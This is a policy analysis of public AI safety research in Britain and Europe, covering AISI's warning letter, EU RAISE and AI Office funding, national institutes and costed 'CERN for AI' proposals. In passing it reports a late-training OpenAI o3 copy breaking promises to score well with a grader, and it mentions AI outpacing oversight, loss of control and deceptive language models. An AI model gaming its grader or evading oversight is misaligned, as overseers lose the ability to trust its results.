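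The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and that one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

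Press coverage made the letter sound slightly more certain. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed to AISI the statement that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations.

AISI depends on the companies for much of the evidence behind its main warning. Measuring how much AI speeds up research at OpenAI or Anthropic requires knowing how their engineers work, which models they use internally and how long projects used to take. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged insight into how companies develop their models. Outsiders who want to check AISI's judgement mostly can't get the same information.

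The Prime Minister's Office responded on the day Burnham read out the letter by announcing a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

AISI's influence depends on the prime minister's priorities. Burnham had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A prime minister who cared mainly about attracting data centres could have thanked the directors without acting on the letter.

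### What critics want AISI to become

Most criticism in autumn 2026 concerned the government more than the quality of AISI's science. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers who wanted Britain to lead globally but struggled to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. Taylor asked in *The House* magazine whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. On 13 October, AISI and senior officials gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee after former company employees warned MPs of catastrophic risks.

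The resulting report called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that it relied on the companies' cooperation and a supply of talented people, neither of which AISI controls. The MPs wanted the government to decide how much risk is acceptable, because it answers to Parliament. That seems right, since a scientist can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but the public should have a say in how much of that risk to accept. At present the companies mostly decide, because AISI has no power to decide and ministers have not set thresholds.

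One answer is to turn AISI into a regulator. Its findings would then have consequences, but it could lose the companies' goodwill, and lawyers would slow down its publications. The other answer is to keep AISI as a research institute and give the powers to a separate body that uses its evidence. That would cost more and require the two to cooperate, but AISI could keep working informally with companies. The second looks better, provided the regulator can get its own access when a company stops cooperating with AISI.

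Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry instead that access to new models can disappear for 17 days, so they want AISI to have work that does not depend on it. This is partly why they propose making AISI the centre of Britain's assurance industry, which they say already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy and has created 12,500 jobs. AISI would develop Inspect into a standard tool for the industry's firms.

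The forecasts behind this proposal are very optimistic. The government's estimate of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 would mean almost twentyfold growth in a few years. Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) gives a global figure of $276 billion for 2030, but this covers security, authentication and risk management as well as testing. *Assuring growth* also notes that most of the technologies still needed research investment before firms could sell them at scale. Demand will also depend on laws that Britain does not have, because many companies will pay for an outside test only if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on it.

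AISI can help these firms by improving Inspect, which it also needs for its own work. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade could promote the industry, leaving AISI free to criticise the firms' tests. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies laboratories, could judge the firms, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest.

Second, they propose that AISI and ARIA develop a research programme on verification or on tracing what AI agents do. Verification means checking that a company or country is keeping a promise about AI without having to trust it. If several governments agreed to limit the computing used to train a model, each would want proof that the others were complying, but none would want foreign inspectors reading its companies' code. Researchers might design chips that record how much computing they have done, or methods that confirm a fact about a training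 run without revealing anything else.

This work suits AISI better, because companies have less reason to invent ways for outsiders to check on them, and AISI could do much of it without unreleased models. Britain is also a plausible neutral party, because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. Burnham wants an international agreement in 2027 with independent checks, and such an agreement would need methods that both the US and China accept.

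The obstacles are mostly political and practical. Britain does not design or make most advanced AI chips, so it would need foreign companies' help to put a recording device in them. The methods would also be of little use if the major powers never agreed to any limits. ARIA's chair works for Anthropic, which leaves ARIA badly placed to design checks on the company, so it would have to resolve that conflict first. The programme would take years, but the senior AISI appointments that the Civil Service Commission listed in 2025 lasted only 24 months.

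AISI's roughly one hundred technical staff already cover at least seven research areas, from cyber attacks to society's resilience. Since October, ministers have also offered AISI's help to other governments and given it a leading role in international standards. Narayan promised a first paper on standards the same day. The extra £120 million will pay for more staff, but AISI has to find them, and the experienced staff who would train them also test the models.

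## What the European Union has built

The EU mostly funds existing research groups, whereas AISI employs its own researchers. In this kind of distributed research programme, the funder shares money and computing time among universities and institutes, and the researchers stay where they are. A single laboratory hires researchers, provides their computers and decides what they study. A distributed programme can draw on more people, but a laboratory can more easily move fifty researchers onto one urgent problem.

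The EU's flagship programme of this kind is RAISE, but nearly all of its research money goes to other sciences. Most of the EU's dedicated AI safety money comes through smaller grants and contracts.

### How RAISE began and what it costs

RAISE comes from the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), which said Europe's researchers and resources were too scattered. The strategy put the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It proposed RAISE as a "virtual institute" that would coordinate research in many places but have no laboratory of its own.

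The virtual institute has two aims. The first, "AI in science", is to use AI to make discoveries in other fields, such as a better battery material. The second, "science for AI", is to do research on AI itself. Safety research belongs mainly under the second, and the strategy includes a promise of reliable and safe AI.

The Commission launched a RAISE pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. The strategy had given its budget as €108 million, but the press release, the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), gave €107 million. The individual calls for proposals total €106.8 million, which matches the second figure to the nearest million. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027*, the spending plan for the EU's main research fund, lists five RAISE topics worth €89.8 million and, in another part of the plan, a sixth worth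 €17 million.

The €107 million total may still change. In a draft revision from May 2026, European Commission officials cut one topic by €2.5 million, though the Commission had not adopted the draft. The total also excludes computing, for which the Commission has promised up to €600 million more.

### How researchers get money and computing time

Researchers generally can't apply for RAISE money alone. The Commission publishes a call, and laboratories from several countries form a consortium and write a joint proposal. Outside experts score the proposals, and the Commission funds the best one or two. According to Ideal-ist, a group of national advisers on EU digital funding, eleven proposals competed for the first two networks. One network will apply AI to materials science and the other to agriculture and pollution, and the Commission expected to fund one proposal for each.

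The winners divide the grant among themselves and can pass up to 15% to outsiders, in grants of no more than €60,000. The €15 million materials network could therefore award 37 grants of the maximum size, each of which might pay one researcher for most of a year. AISI's Challenge Fund offered more than three times as much per project.

EuroHPC provides computing time separately. Some EU-funded projects can use its machines without a second scientific review and with priority over other users. This rule is sensible because a team that has won a grant shouldn't have to spend months persuading another committee that its work is worth doing.

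The €600 million is meant to buy European scientists and start-ups dedicated time on the future AI Gigafactories. At €2 per GPU-hour, it would pay for 300 million GPU-hours, more than Isambard-AI could supply in six years. Nobody can use those hours yet because the EU only opened the call to build the sites in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

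### The Hub and the pledges

On 15 October 2026, RAISE opened its Hub, an online gateway to people, data, computing power and expertise for AI in science (EGI, *RAISE Hub*, 2026). The Hub should help a biologist at a small university who doesn't know which supercomputer to apply to, but it doesn't add any computing time.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), seven companies and foundations made pledges at a summit in Dublin that day: the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Pledges can include AI models, computing capacity, software licences, data and training, and other organisations can still join.

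Each organisation has to show sustained support for science beyond its direct commercial interests. The Commission will find this hard to judge, because Nvidia sells chips and Elsevier sells access to scientific papers, so both could gain customers by giving researchers a free trial. The researchers may still benefit, but they could also build their work around a tool that becomes expensive when the pledge ends. The Commission warned in its own strategy that scientists who turn to private providers can become locked in.

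Google DeepMind and Mistral, which donate to RAISE, also develop general-purpose models, which the Commission regulates. Their donations create little conflict of interest when a chemist uses them to search for new materials, but would create more if a RAISE team used donated access to look for faults in the donor's models.

RAISE's governance is not yet complete. The Commission was accepting applications for RAISE's academic advisory board until 4 September 2026, ten months after the launch (era.gv.at's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026)).

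### How much goes to safety research

The table divides the RAISE pilot by purpose and adds two EU programmes outside it that are clearly about the risks of AI.

| Programme | € million | Purpose | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE thematic networks | 27.8 | AI for materials, agriculture and pollution research | No |
| RAISE automated laboratories | 32.0 | AI that plans and runs experiments | No |
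| RAISE doctoral networks | 30.0 | PhDs that use AI in other sciences | No |
| RAISE "Science for AI" | 17.0 | Fundamental research on AI | Possibly |
| Assessing general-purpose AI | 7.0 | Ways to measure models' abilities and risks | Yes |
| AI Office safety contracts | 9.1 | Risk models and tests to help enforce the AI Act | Yes |

About 84% of the pilot's funding is for AI in science, and the rules exclude most safety researchers from that part. Doctoral projects must produce results in another scientific discipline, so a PhD on why language models deceive people would struggle to qualify. *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, a set of slides for applicants to the materials network, says that materials scientists should lead it rather than AI specialists, which makes sense for a materials programme.

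RAISE has a working group on trustworthy AI, which deals with openness, integrity and reproducibility in research, according to RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*. It might ask whether other scientists can repeat a discovery made with AI, which is a different question from whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

The €17 million for "Science for AI" is the only part of the pilot that could pay for much safety research. The call, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, is for leading AI institutes to work together as a distributed "European AI Institute" and set a research agenda for the next five years. It does not mention safety, so the winning consortium could study it or spend the whole grant on making AI more capable.

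The €7 million programme is much more useful for safety. Its call, published on CORDIS as *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, is for ways to predict new abilities, find hidden ones and measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The results should help the AI Office evaluate models. British groups could also apply.

Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* records 28 proposals for this funding, of which 20 passed the quality threshold. The applicants behind those 20 requested €75.2 million in total, an eighth of what the Commission may spend on Gigafactory time. The Commission funded two. The "Science for AI" call attracted four proposals for its single grant. Some of the 20 may have only just passed, and the same researchers may have joined several consortia, but money still seems to have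 been scarcer than people willing to do the work.

The same funding round offered €30 million for better ways to train general-purpose models and €20 million for soft robots. In 2025 the EU planned to invest €1.6 billion in AI through its research fund, and the €7 million was less than 0.5% of that.

The two programmes outside RAISE together provide about €16 million for safety research over several years, while AISI has £66 million a year. The EU total is a minimum, because general research grants also fund some safety work that isn't labelled as such, but there would have to be a lot of this work to close the gap.

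### The AI Office

Unlike AISI, the Commission's AI Office is a regulator, but it needs research to do its job. Before it can fine a company for failing to control a serious risk, it has to know how to measure that risk.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. Only one of its units specialises in AI safety, so it has far fewer people who can test a model than AISI has.

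The office therefore buys much of its expertise. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a tender for safety work worth €9,080,000, divided into six contracts:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI
- software for testing AI agents

FAR.AI leads the team that won the first contract. Over three years, the team will work out how someone might use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, build tests for the most worrying scenarios and assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The team includes SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks, along with three subcontractors.

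The contracts average about €1.5 million, which is small for such difficult work. If six organisations shared that equally for three years, each would get about €84,000 a year, roughly enough for one researcher. The contracts are affordable partly because foundations had already paid to build up organisations such as FAR.AI. The Commission gets experienced people quickly and cheaply, but it can't count on keeping them, and it loses much of their knowledge when a contract ends.

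The AI Act also gives the office a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise on how to test models and can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can respond by investigating the model. This gives outside scientists more formal influence than they have in Britain. But panel members have other jobs and no shared laboratory, so others will have to run the experiments behind most alerts.

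The Commission's own science service can help with some of that. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies by outside researchers on how to measure the computing, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models. Like the contracts, these studies help the Commission understand the science but do not give it a large team to do research.

### National institutes and ELLIS

France created its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that specialises in digital regulation. France did not create a new legal body, and the members keep their own staff and budgets, so there is no single figure to compare with AISI's budget.

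INESIA could start quickly because its members already had experts and equipment. The testing laboratory, for example, had been evaluating AI systems for years. But the laboratory's scientists also have other customers, and the cybersecurity agency has networks to defend. In an emergency, AISI's directors can tell their staff to stop other work and test a new model, while INESIA has to ask several organisations to lend people.

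Germany divides the work among several bodies and has no umbrella institute like INESIA. Its Federal Office for Information Security studies attacks on AI systems, while universities and public research centres do most of the longer-term research. One of these centres, the CISPA cybersecurity centre in Saarbrücken, has led ELSA, a European network on secure and safe AI. None of these bodies was originally set up to test frontier models before release.

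Spain has a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, but its main job is to supervise how organisations follow the AI Act. An institute's name can therefore be misleading when counting Europe's research capacity, because a country may have an AI agency staffed mainly by inspectors and do most of its safety research in a university.

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of university groups rather than a laboratory. Leading machine learning researchers founded it in 2018, partly to stop talented people leaving for American companies. Its members stay at their own universities, meet in research programmes and jointly supervise PhD students, who usually spend time in two countries. ELSA grew out of this network and received about €7.5 million from the EU.

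ELLIS has also started to build institutes with their own staff. The one in Tübingen includes a group working on AI safety and alignment, although most of the institute's research is on other topics. The private Hector Foundation has pledged the institute €100 million, almost as much as the EU has put into the whole RAISE pilot.

### The case for distribution

Europe's AI researchers live in dozens of cities. Many have permanent university posts, students to supervise and children at school, and would not move for a new institute. Grants let them start work where they are. With grants, several groups can also try different approaches to a problem that nobody knows how to solve, and can check one another's results. A single laboratory may waste years if its director backs the wrong theory.

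Distributing the money is also much easier for 27 governments to accept than choosing one site, because many countries get a share. When the European Medicines Agency had to leave London after the Brexit vote, Amsterdam and Milan tied in the final ballot, and ministers drew lots to decide. Italy then challenged the result in court. RAISE avoided such an argument by using an existing research budget and leaving the researchers where they were.

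That should also make distribution faster, but the EU's slow procedures cancel much of the advantage. The "Science for AI" call opened on 15 January 2026 and closed in April, and the EU expects to sign the grant by 15 December. At the rate AISI estimated, the hacking tasks that models can complete become about five times longer over those eleven months. A safety proposal written in January could be out of date before any money arrives.

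The Commission could fix this without building a laboratory. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, lets programme directors choose teams and move money quickly. An evaluation of its first five years found that it worked faster than traditional funders and attracted many ideas, according to the *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The Centre wants RAISE to run some of its projects the way SPRIND does.

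### The case against it

Small grants rarely add up to a large team. If ten institutes shared the €17 million for "Science for AI" equally over four years, each would get €425,000 a year, enough for four or five researchers. Ten such groups can do valuable work on open-weight models, but they would find it much harder to train a series of large models together, because that takes engineers who work closely every day and one person who can decide how to use the chips.

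The Centre for Future Generations, which is promoting its own plan for a "CERN for AI", argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by putting many excellent researchers and a lot of computing power in the same place. It therefore wants a central hub with its own research teams, working alongside distributed projects. The companies' history is good evidence about how to build frontier models but weaker evidence about how to study their safety, because safety research can also be done across organisations. AISI ran its persuasion study with several universities, and researchers from two organisations worked together on the reward-seeking study.

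After the Commission published its strategy, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations said it was "trying to do too many things at once". *The RAISE trilemma*, his paper for the Centre, sets out three options: give academics computing time, create an agency like SPRIND, or build a frontier laboratory with its own staff. Reddel's criticism is fair on safety. RAISE has to serve farmers, chemists and AI researchers with €107 million, and none of it is reserved for studying whether frontier models are dangerous.

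When two groups unknowingly run the same experiment, they waste some money but also show whether the result holds up. Duplicating tools is harder to justify. The AI Office is paying for software to test AI agents, although AISI already gives Inspect away. The contractor could build on Inspect and spend the money on what Inspect lacks, which would also make it easier to compare the EU's results with Britain's.

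Testing unreleased models is the work least suited to being spread across many institutions. A company might lend a new model to one secure team for two weeks, but sending it to twenty universities, each with its own computer security and visiting students, would be reckless. The testers also have to agree quickly on what they found, because the company may be about to release the model. The AI Office is the EU's most obvious candidate for this job. It has legal powers that AISI lacks, but it would need many more technical staff to use them well, and companies may hesitate to show an unfinished model to a body that can fine them.

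## Proposals for a single European institute

Some researchers and politicians want Europe to build one large public institute for AI instead of spreading its money so widely. They usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but their plans for it differ greatly. In one proposal, the institute would give scientists across the continent better computers and data. In another, it would buy 400,000 AI chips and hire 3,000 people to develop AI that governments and companies can trust.

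### What CERN is

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. None of them could afford a large particle accelerator alone, and many of their best physicists were leaving for the United States. Four of CERN's features matter for the AI proposals:

- A treaty created it, so no single government or EU body can close it or change its mission.
- Its member countries share the cost through yearly subscriptions, roughly in proportion to national income.
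- Its main machines are on one site, on the border between Switzerland and France.
- It publishes its results, and the treaty keeps it out of military research.

CERN's treaty makes its funding unusually reliable. Member countries commit to paying for at least seven years (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, *Building CERN for AI*, 2025), so physicists can plan machines that take decades to build and use.

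Setting up an institute by treaty is slow. In December 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed the shared laboratory that became CERN. According to Seifert's timeline in *all sounds good except when you look*, the founders took about three and a half years to agree on the convention and its financing, and then had to ratify it.

CERN is also less centralised than its single site suggests. Most of the physicists who use it work for universities elsewhere, and they travel to Geneva for an experiment or analyse the data at home, although Juijn, Pataki and colleagues say in *CERN for AI* that CERN employs about 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. CERN mainly centralises the machine and the engineers who run it. An AI institute could do the same, and would have even less need to bring researchers to the machine, because they can use a supercomputer from anywhere.

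### The proposals side by side

Proposals for a single European AI institute predate ChatGPT by several years. The European Commission's white paper on AI called for a "lighthouse centre" to attract the best researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*. Holger Hoos, a German computer scientist, welcomed this as a step towards the CERN for AI that his research confederation, Claire, already wanted.

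In April 2024 the Commission's chief scientific advisers proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), as Science|Business reported in *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024). The Centre for Future Generations published its first plan on 4 September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, and a detailed blueprint in 2025. Early in 2026 Hoos and Irgens's *The European Commission is playing with words* called for a central research centre on the original CERN model.

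The newest plan is the first to attract substantial funding. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026).

| Plan | Mission | Site | Cost | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDIRAS | Help academics in every field use AI | Spread across Europe | Left to the Commission | A facility funded by the Commission |
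| Centre for Future Generations | Develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI, and useful applications | One hub for researchers and one to five for computers | €30–35 billion over three years | A board of member governments, under EU law |
| Hoos and Irgens | Restore Europe's technological sovereignty through large-scale science | One research centre | Large and long-term; Claire's request in 2024 was €100 billion over six years | A treaty, with a scientist and a political delegate from each country |
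| EFAI | Pursue long-term, open AI research and create start-ups | One laboratory using several countries' computers | Over €1 billion to start, plus computing time | A consortium of countries, with private partners |

Renda's plan, published by the think tank CEPS, is harder to place in the table because it combines EDIRAS, Claire's "AI moonshot" and a fund for Europe's digital public infrastructure in one large initiative. This might attract more governments, since each could find something it liked. But EDIRAS is spread out, Claire wants a central facility, and a fund needs no laboratory. Whoever ran the initiative would still have to choose between these models, or divide the money and lose much of the benefit of pooling it.

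### The distributed institute

EDIRAS would offer scientists computing power, cloud storage, good data and training. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, said that spreading the institute across several sites would involve all parts of Europe and that a single site was outdated now that people work from home. A Commission source also doubted that member states would agree on one location.

Hoos objected that the plan was too narrow, because it left out AI for manufacturing and public administration, and that the Commission could appear to carry it out by renaming "rather ineffective existing initiatives". The advisers replied in Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* that Claire was itself a distributed organisation.

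A Commission source expected a pilot within the EU's existing research programme, with expansion from 2028, and RAISE has roughly followed that path. Like CERN, EDIRAS would pool public money, but it would have neither a treaty nor a single site. It would also do little for safety research, since its purpose is to help scientists in other fields.

### The institute for trustworthy AI

The Centre for Future Generations gives safety a much larger role. Juijn and colleagues propose that the institute run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as interpretability and AI systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. They argue that Europe should not try to beat American companies by using the same methods, because the companies have more experience, secret techniques and better machines.

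Under the blueprint, programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside groups, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or daily collaboration. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest choosing projects so ambitious that the institute would be worthwhile even if only one in ten met its goal.

Member governments would sit on the main board, with votes weighted partly by how much they paid. They would appoint the director and decide major questions, such as whether to release a powerful model, but would not be involved in daily management. Two boards of outside experts would advise them, one auditing whether the institute was keeping to its mission and the other checking how it scaled up and released its models.

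This design keeps CERN's shared funding and most of its concentration, but not its treaty. The Centre prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money. One such body, EuroHPC, was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. That was far quicker than CERN, but it is weak evidence of how soon an institute could start research. By the end of 2023, EuroHPC had only 36 staff and had missed its recruitment target, which the blueprint itself calls a cautionary tale.

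### The complaint about the label

Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, the confederation formerly called Claire, had argued since 2023 that Europe's AI research lacked scale and focus. Their 2026 article draws on a report that Cairne published in December 2025, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). In it, they accuse the Commission of using a popular idea's name for something else.

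Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission then described two of its programmes as "akin to a CERN for AI". One was AI for Science, which Hoos and Irgens call largely a bundle of research grants. The other was the AI Gigafactories. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the official tender describes them as "predominantly industrial, market-driven".

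Hoos and Irgens judge a CERN for AI by six attributes. It should have a treaty, independence from companies and from any single government or institution, a governing body that includes both scientists and politicians, long-term funding, one physical centre, and visiting researchers who take what they learn home. They also insist on purely public funding, so that private interests can't influence decisions.

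Their complaint about the Commission is fair, since neither programme has a treaty, a central laboratory or its own body of visiting researchers. But the same test would exclude the Centre for Future Generations' institute, which would be an EU body with private funders. A strict definition stops the name from being used loosely, but it doesn't settle whether a treaty is worth waiting several years for. A treaty is easier to justify if the institute is supposed to criticise governments and companies than if it mainly needs to get chips quickly.

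EFAI passes part of the test because a coalition of countries started it, as Hoos and Irgens wanted, and it promises open science. However, €800 million of its first €1 billion or so comes over five years from private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's owner. Its legal form will be an EDIC, a consortium that EU countries set up with the Commission's approval. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

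The participating countries also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That is about twice what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, and at €2 an hour the five-year total would be worth €1 billion. EFAI would be very well equipped for a public research laboratory, but still far smaller than the institute the Centre for Future Generations proposes.

### What €30 to 35 billion would buy

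Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €31.5 billion for the first three years:

| Item | € billion |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, at €65,000 each | 13.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Connections between the chips | 5.0 |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1.0 |

Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the institute would have 400,000 chips, about 73 times as many as Isambard-AI. The arithmetic is mostly correct, except that the stated assumptions about electricity give a bill of about €0.9 billion instead of €1.5 billion. The difference is only 2% of the total cost.

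The Centre compares this sum with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, which has about €95 billion for seven years. The institute would cost about a third as much in total, but over only three years. It would need between €10 billion and €11.7 billion a year, which is 74% to 86% of Horizon Europe's annual average of €13.6 billion. Its annual cost would also be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay in subscriptions each year.

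Juijn and colleagues accept that the EU could not simply move this much money from its existing budget. They suggest joint borrowing, as the EU did during the pandemic, or a mix of EU, national and private money. Governments are now negotiating the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from entrepreneurs and scientists, asks for "flagship institutions" and warns that anything left out of that budget will not exist before 2035.

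After the first three years, the institute would still need nearly €7 billion a year to keep the same number of chips working. AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. Replacing the chips and their connections every four years would cost €4.5 billion a year, and staff, energy and operations would add €2.3 billion.

### Whether the estimate still holds

Juijn and colleagues made the estimate in September 2024, based on what the institute would need to compete with leading companies by 2026. The blueprint used the same total in 2025. The total is still a reasonable price for 200,000 chips of that generation, but companies have since greatly increased their spending.

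In February 2026 Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. At that rate it would spend as much as the institute's three-year budget, about $37 billion, in less than three months. However, much of Alphabet's spending goes on serving customers rather than on research.

Alphabet spent about $52 billion in 2024, so its spending will have more than tripled in two years. If the institute's hardware budget had to grow at the same rate, it would rise from €24.5 billion to about €84 billion, and the total would pass €90 billion. That is close to the €100 billion Claire wanted, although it would have spread the money over six years.

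This calculation is crude, because an institute exploring neglected approaches doesn't have to match Alphabet's computing power. The blueprint itself cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built strong models with relatively few resources. But the Centre can't fully rely on both arguments, because the institute needs much less than €31.5 billion if clever methods can replace a large share of the computing, and now needs much more if its machines have to be competitive.

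Juijn and colleagues say that the institute could rent out its chips if the research failed, so most of the infrastructure spending would not be lost. That would work while chips are scarce, but not as well if the institute failed because the whole industry had built too much computing capacity, since other owners would be trying to rent out their chips too.

### The argument for a public frontier laboratory

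The case for spending on this scale in the name of safety rests on four premises:

1. Making advanced AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem.
2. Companies will not solve it by themselves.
3. Solving it requires training models at the frontier.
4. Only pooled public money can pay for that training.

The claim that safety is unsolved is the easiest to defend. Petropoulos and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission that current techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. AISI's directors told the British prime minister much the same in November 2026. Some people think safety will come from many small improvements rather than one scientific discovery, but they would still want the research.

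Juijn and colleagues doubt that companies will do enough, for two reasons. Companies tend to copy one another's methods, so a flaw in the shared approach may make them all fail. They also compete to release products. OpenAI, for example, promised computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI, then failed to provide it because other work seemed more urgent. But companies publish much of the most cited safety research, and they may still solve the problem. The case for a European institute requires only that relying on them entirely would be unwise.

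The premise about money is weaker than it was in 2024. Private partners are providing most of EFAI's initial funding, and the Centre expects companies to pay for part of its own institute. Private investors already pay for frontier training at American companies, but they are unlikely to fund frontier training whose main purpose is to make AI safer and whose results go to everyone. Public money is therefore probably necessary for this kind of laboratory, though one rich country or a small group of countries could provide it without the whole EU.

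### Whether safety research needs a public frontier model

The cost of safety research depends largely on whether it needs frontier-scale training. If it doesn't, Europe could do most of it for a small fraction of €31.5 billion.

Some safety research probably requires the computing power to train and study large models. Models can behave differently as they become larger or train for longer. For example, a copy of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke promises to score well with a grader. Juijn and colleagues also expect further progress in interpretability to require a lot of computing. And some safety methods have to be part of a model's training from the beginning.

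The best reason for a public laboratory is that a safe design has to be competitive before anyone will use it. Suppose a European team invents a model that can prove its answers stay within certain limits, but has only built a small one. Companies could reasonably ignore it, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. A company might pay for a large version if the method looked likely to improve its products, but not if it made them slower or more expensive. A public laboratory would be most useful for these safe but commercially unattractive designs.

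However, researchers can already study many safety questions in open-weight models. Juijn and colleagues accept that if open models compete at the frontier, it makes less sense for the institute to build all its own models from scratch. They write that it should then put more effort into improving the safety of existing ones.

Their argument for building closed models applies in a different situation, where open models become dangerous enough that governments should restrict them. The institute would then have to train its own models because it could no longer get new ones from others. That is a real possibility, but an institute could prepare for it by keeping a skilled team and an option to rent more chips, instead of buying 400,000 in advance.

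Experiments on training are harder. The table shows the estimated cost of using larger models to repeat Geodesic Research's comparison of four training texts. The estimates assume that each tenfold increase in model size requires a hundred times as much computing, and that a GPU-hour costs €2.

| Size of each model | GPU-hours for four versions | Cost | Share of EFAI's yearly allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
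| 6.9 billion parameters | 80,000 | €160,000 | 0.08% |
| 69 billion | 8 million | €16 million | 8% |
| 690 billion | 800 million | €1.6 billion | Eight years' worth |

EFAI could run twelve of the middle-sized comparisons a year if it did nothing else, but it could not run the largest one within its planned five years. The largest would cost about 5% of the Centre's €31.5 billion. These figures leave out failed runs, engineers and the later stages of training, which have become a large part of the cost of a frontier model. Even if the true cost were three times as high, Europe could run a few very large safety experiments without a laboratory that permanently competes at the frontier.

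Researchers could also start with small models and move to larger ones only when the results justify it. If an effect grows steadily from 1 billion parameters to 7 billion and then to 69 billion, they can predict with some confidence what will happen at 690 billion. If it shrinks or reverses, they need a larger test. This method would fail for dangers that appear suddenly in frontier models, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

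A public model would not replace access to company models. For research on the chatbots Europeans use, a legal right of access would be cheaper and more informative than a laboratory.

Only a minority of safety questions therefore require training frontier models, and fewer still require constantly competing at the frontier. The strongest remaining argument for the bigger institute is that it would provide insurance against losing access. Companies or the US government could cut off access, as Britain found in September 2026, and a team that had never trained a large model would need years to learn how. Governments may think this insurance is worth paying for, but their reasons would be mainly economic and military.

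The Centre's budget supports this reading. The blueprint reserves at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational work, such as interpretability and reliability. The rest could go to larger models, applications and hardware. A quarter of €31.5 billion over three years is about €2.6 billion a year, more than thirty times AISI's annual budget. If safety were the only goal, it might make sense to build that part first.

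### Objections and replies

CERN did not have to compete with companies for the best particle physicists, because their research had no commercial product. AI researchers can earn far more at a company, which will probably also have more chips. The Centre proposes to compete by paying an average of €500,000 per employee, which would be extraordinary for a public body in Europe. That would attract many good researchers, though perhaps not the few whom companies offer millions. Like AISI, the institute could also offer them freedom from pressure to develop products.

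Commercial rivalry also shortens the useful life of the investment. CERN's newest collider has been the most powerful in the world for well over a decade, but the AI institute's computers would fall behind within a few years, and governments would have to decide each time whether to pay for new ones. This is a good argument for the long commitments that Hoos and Irgens want, or for a smaller institute that doesn't depend on having the best computers.

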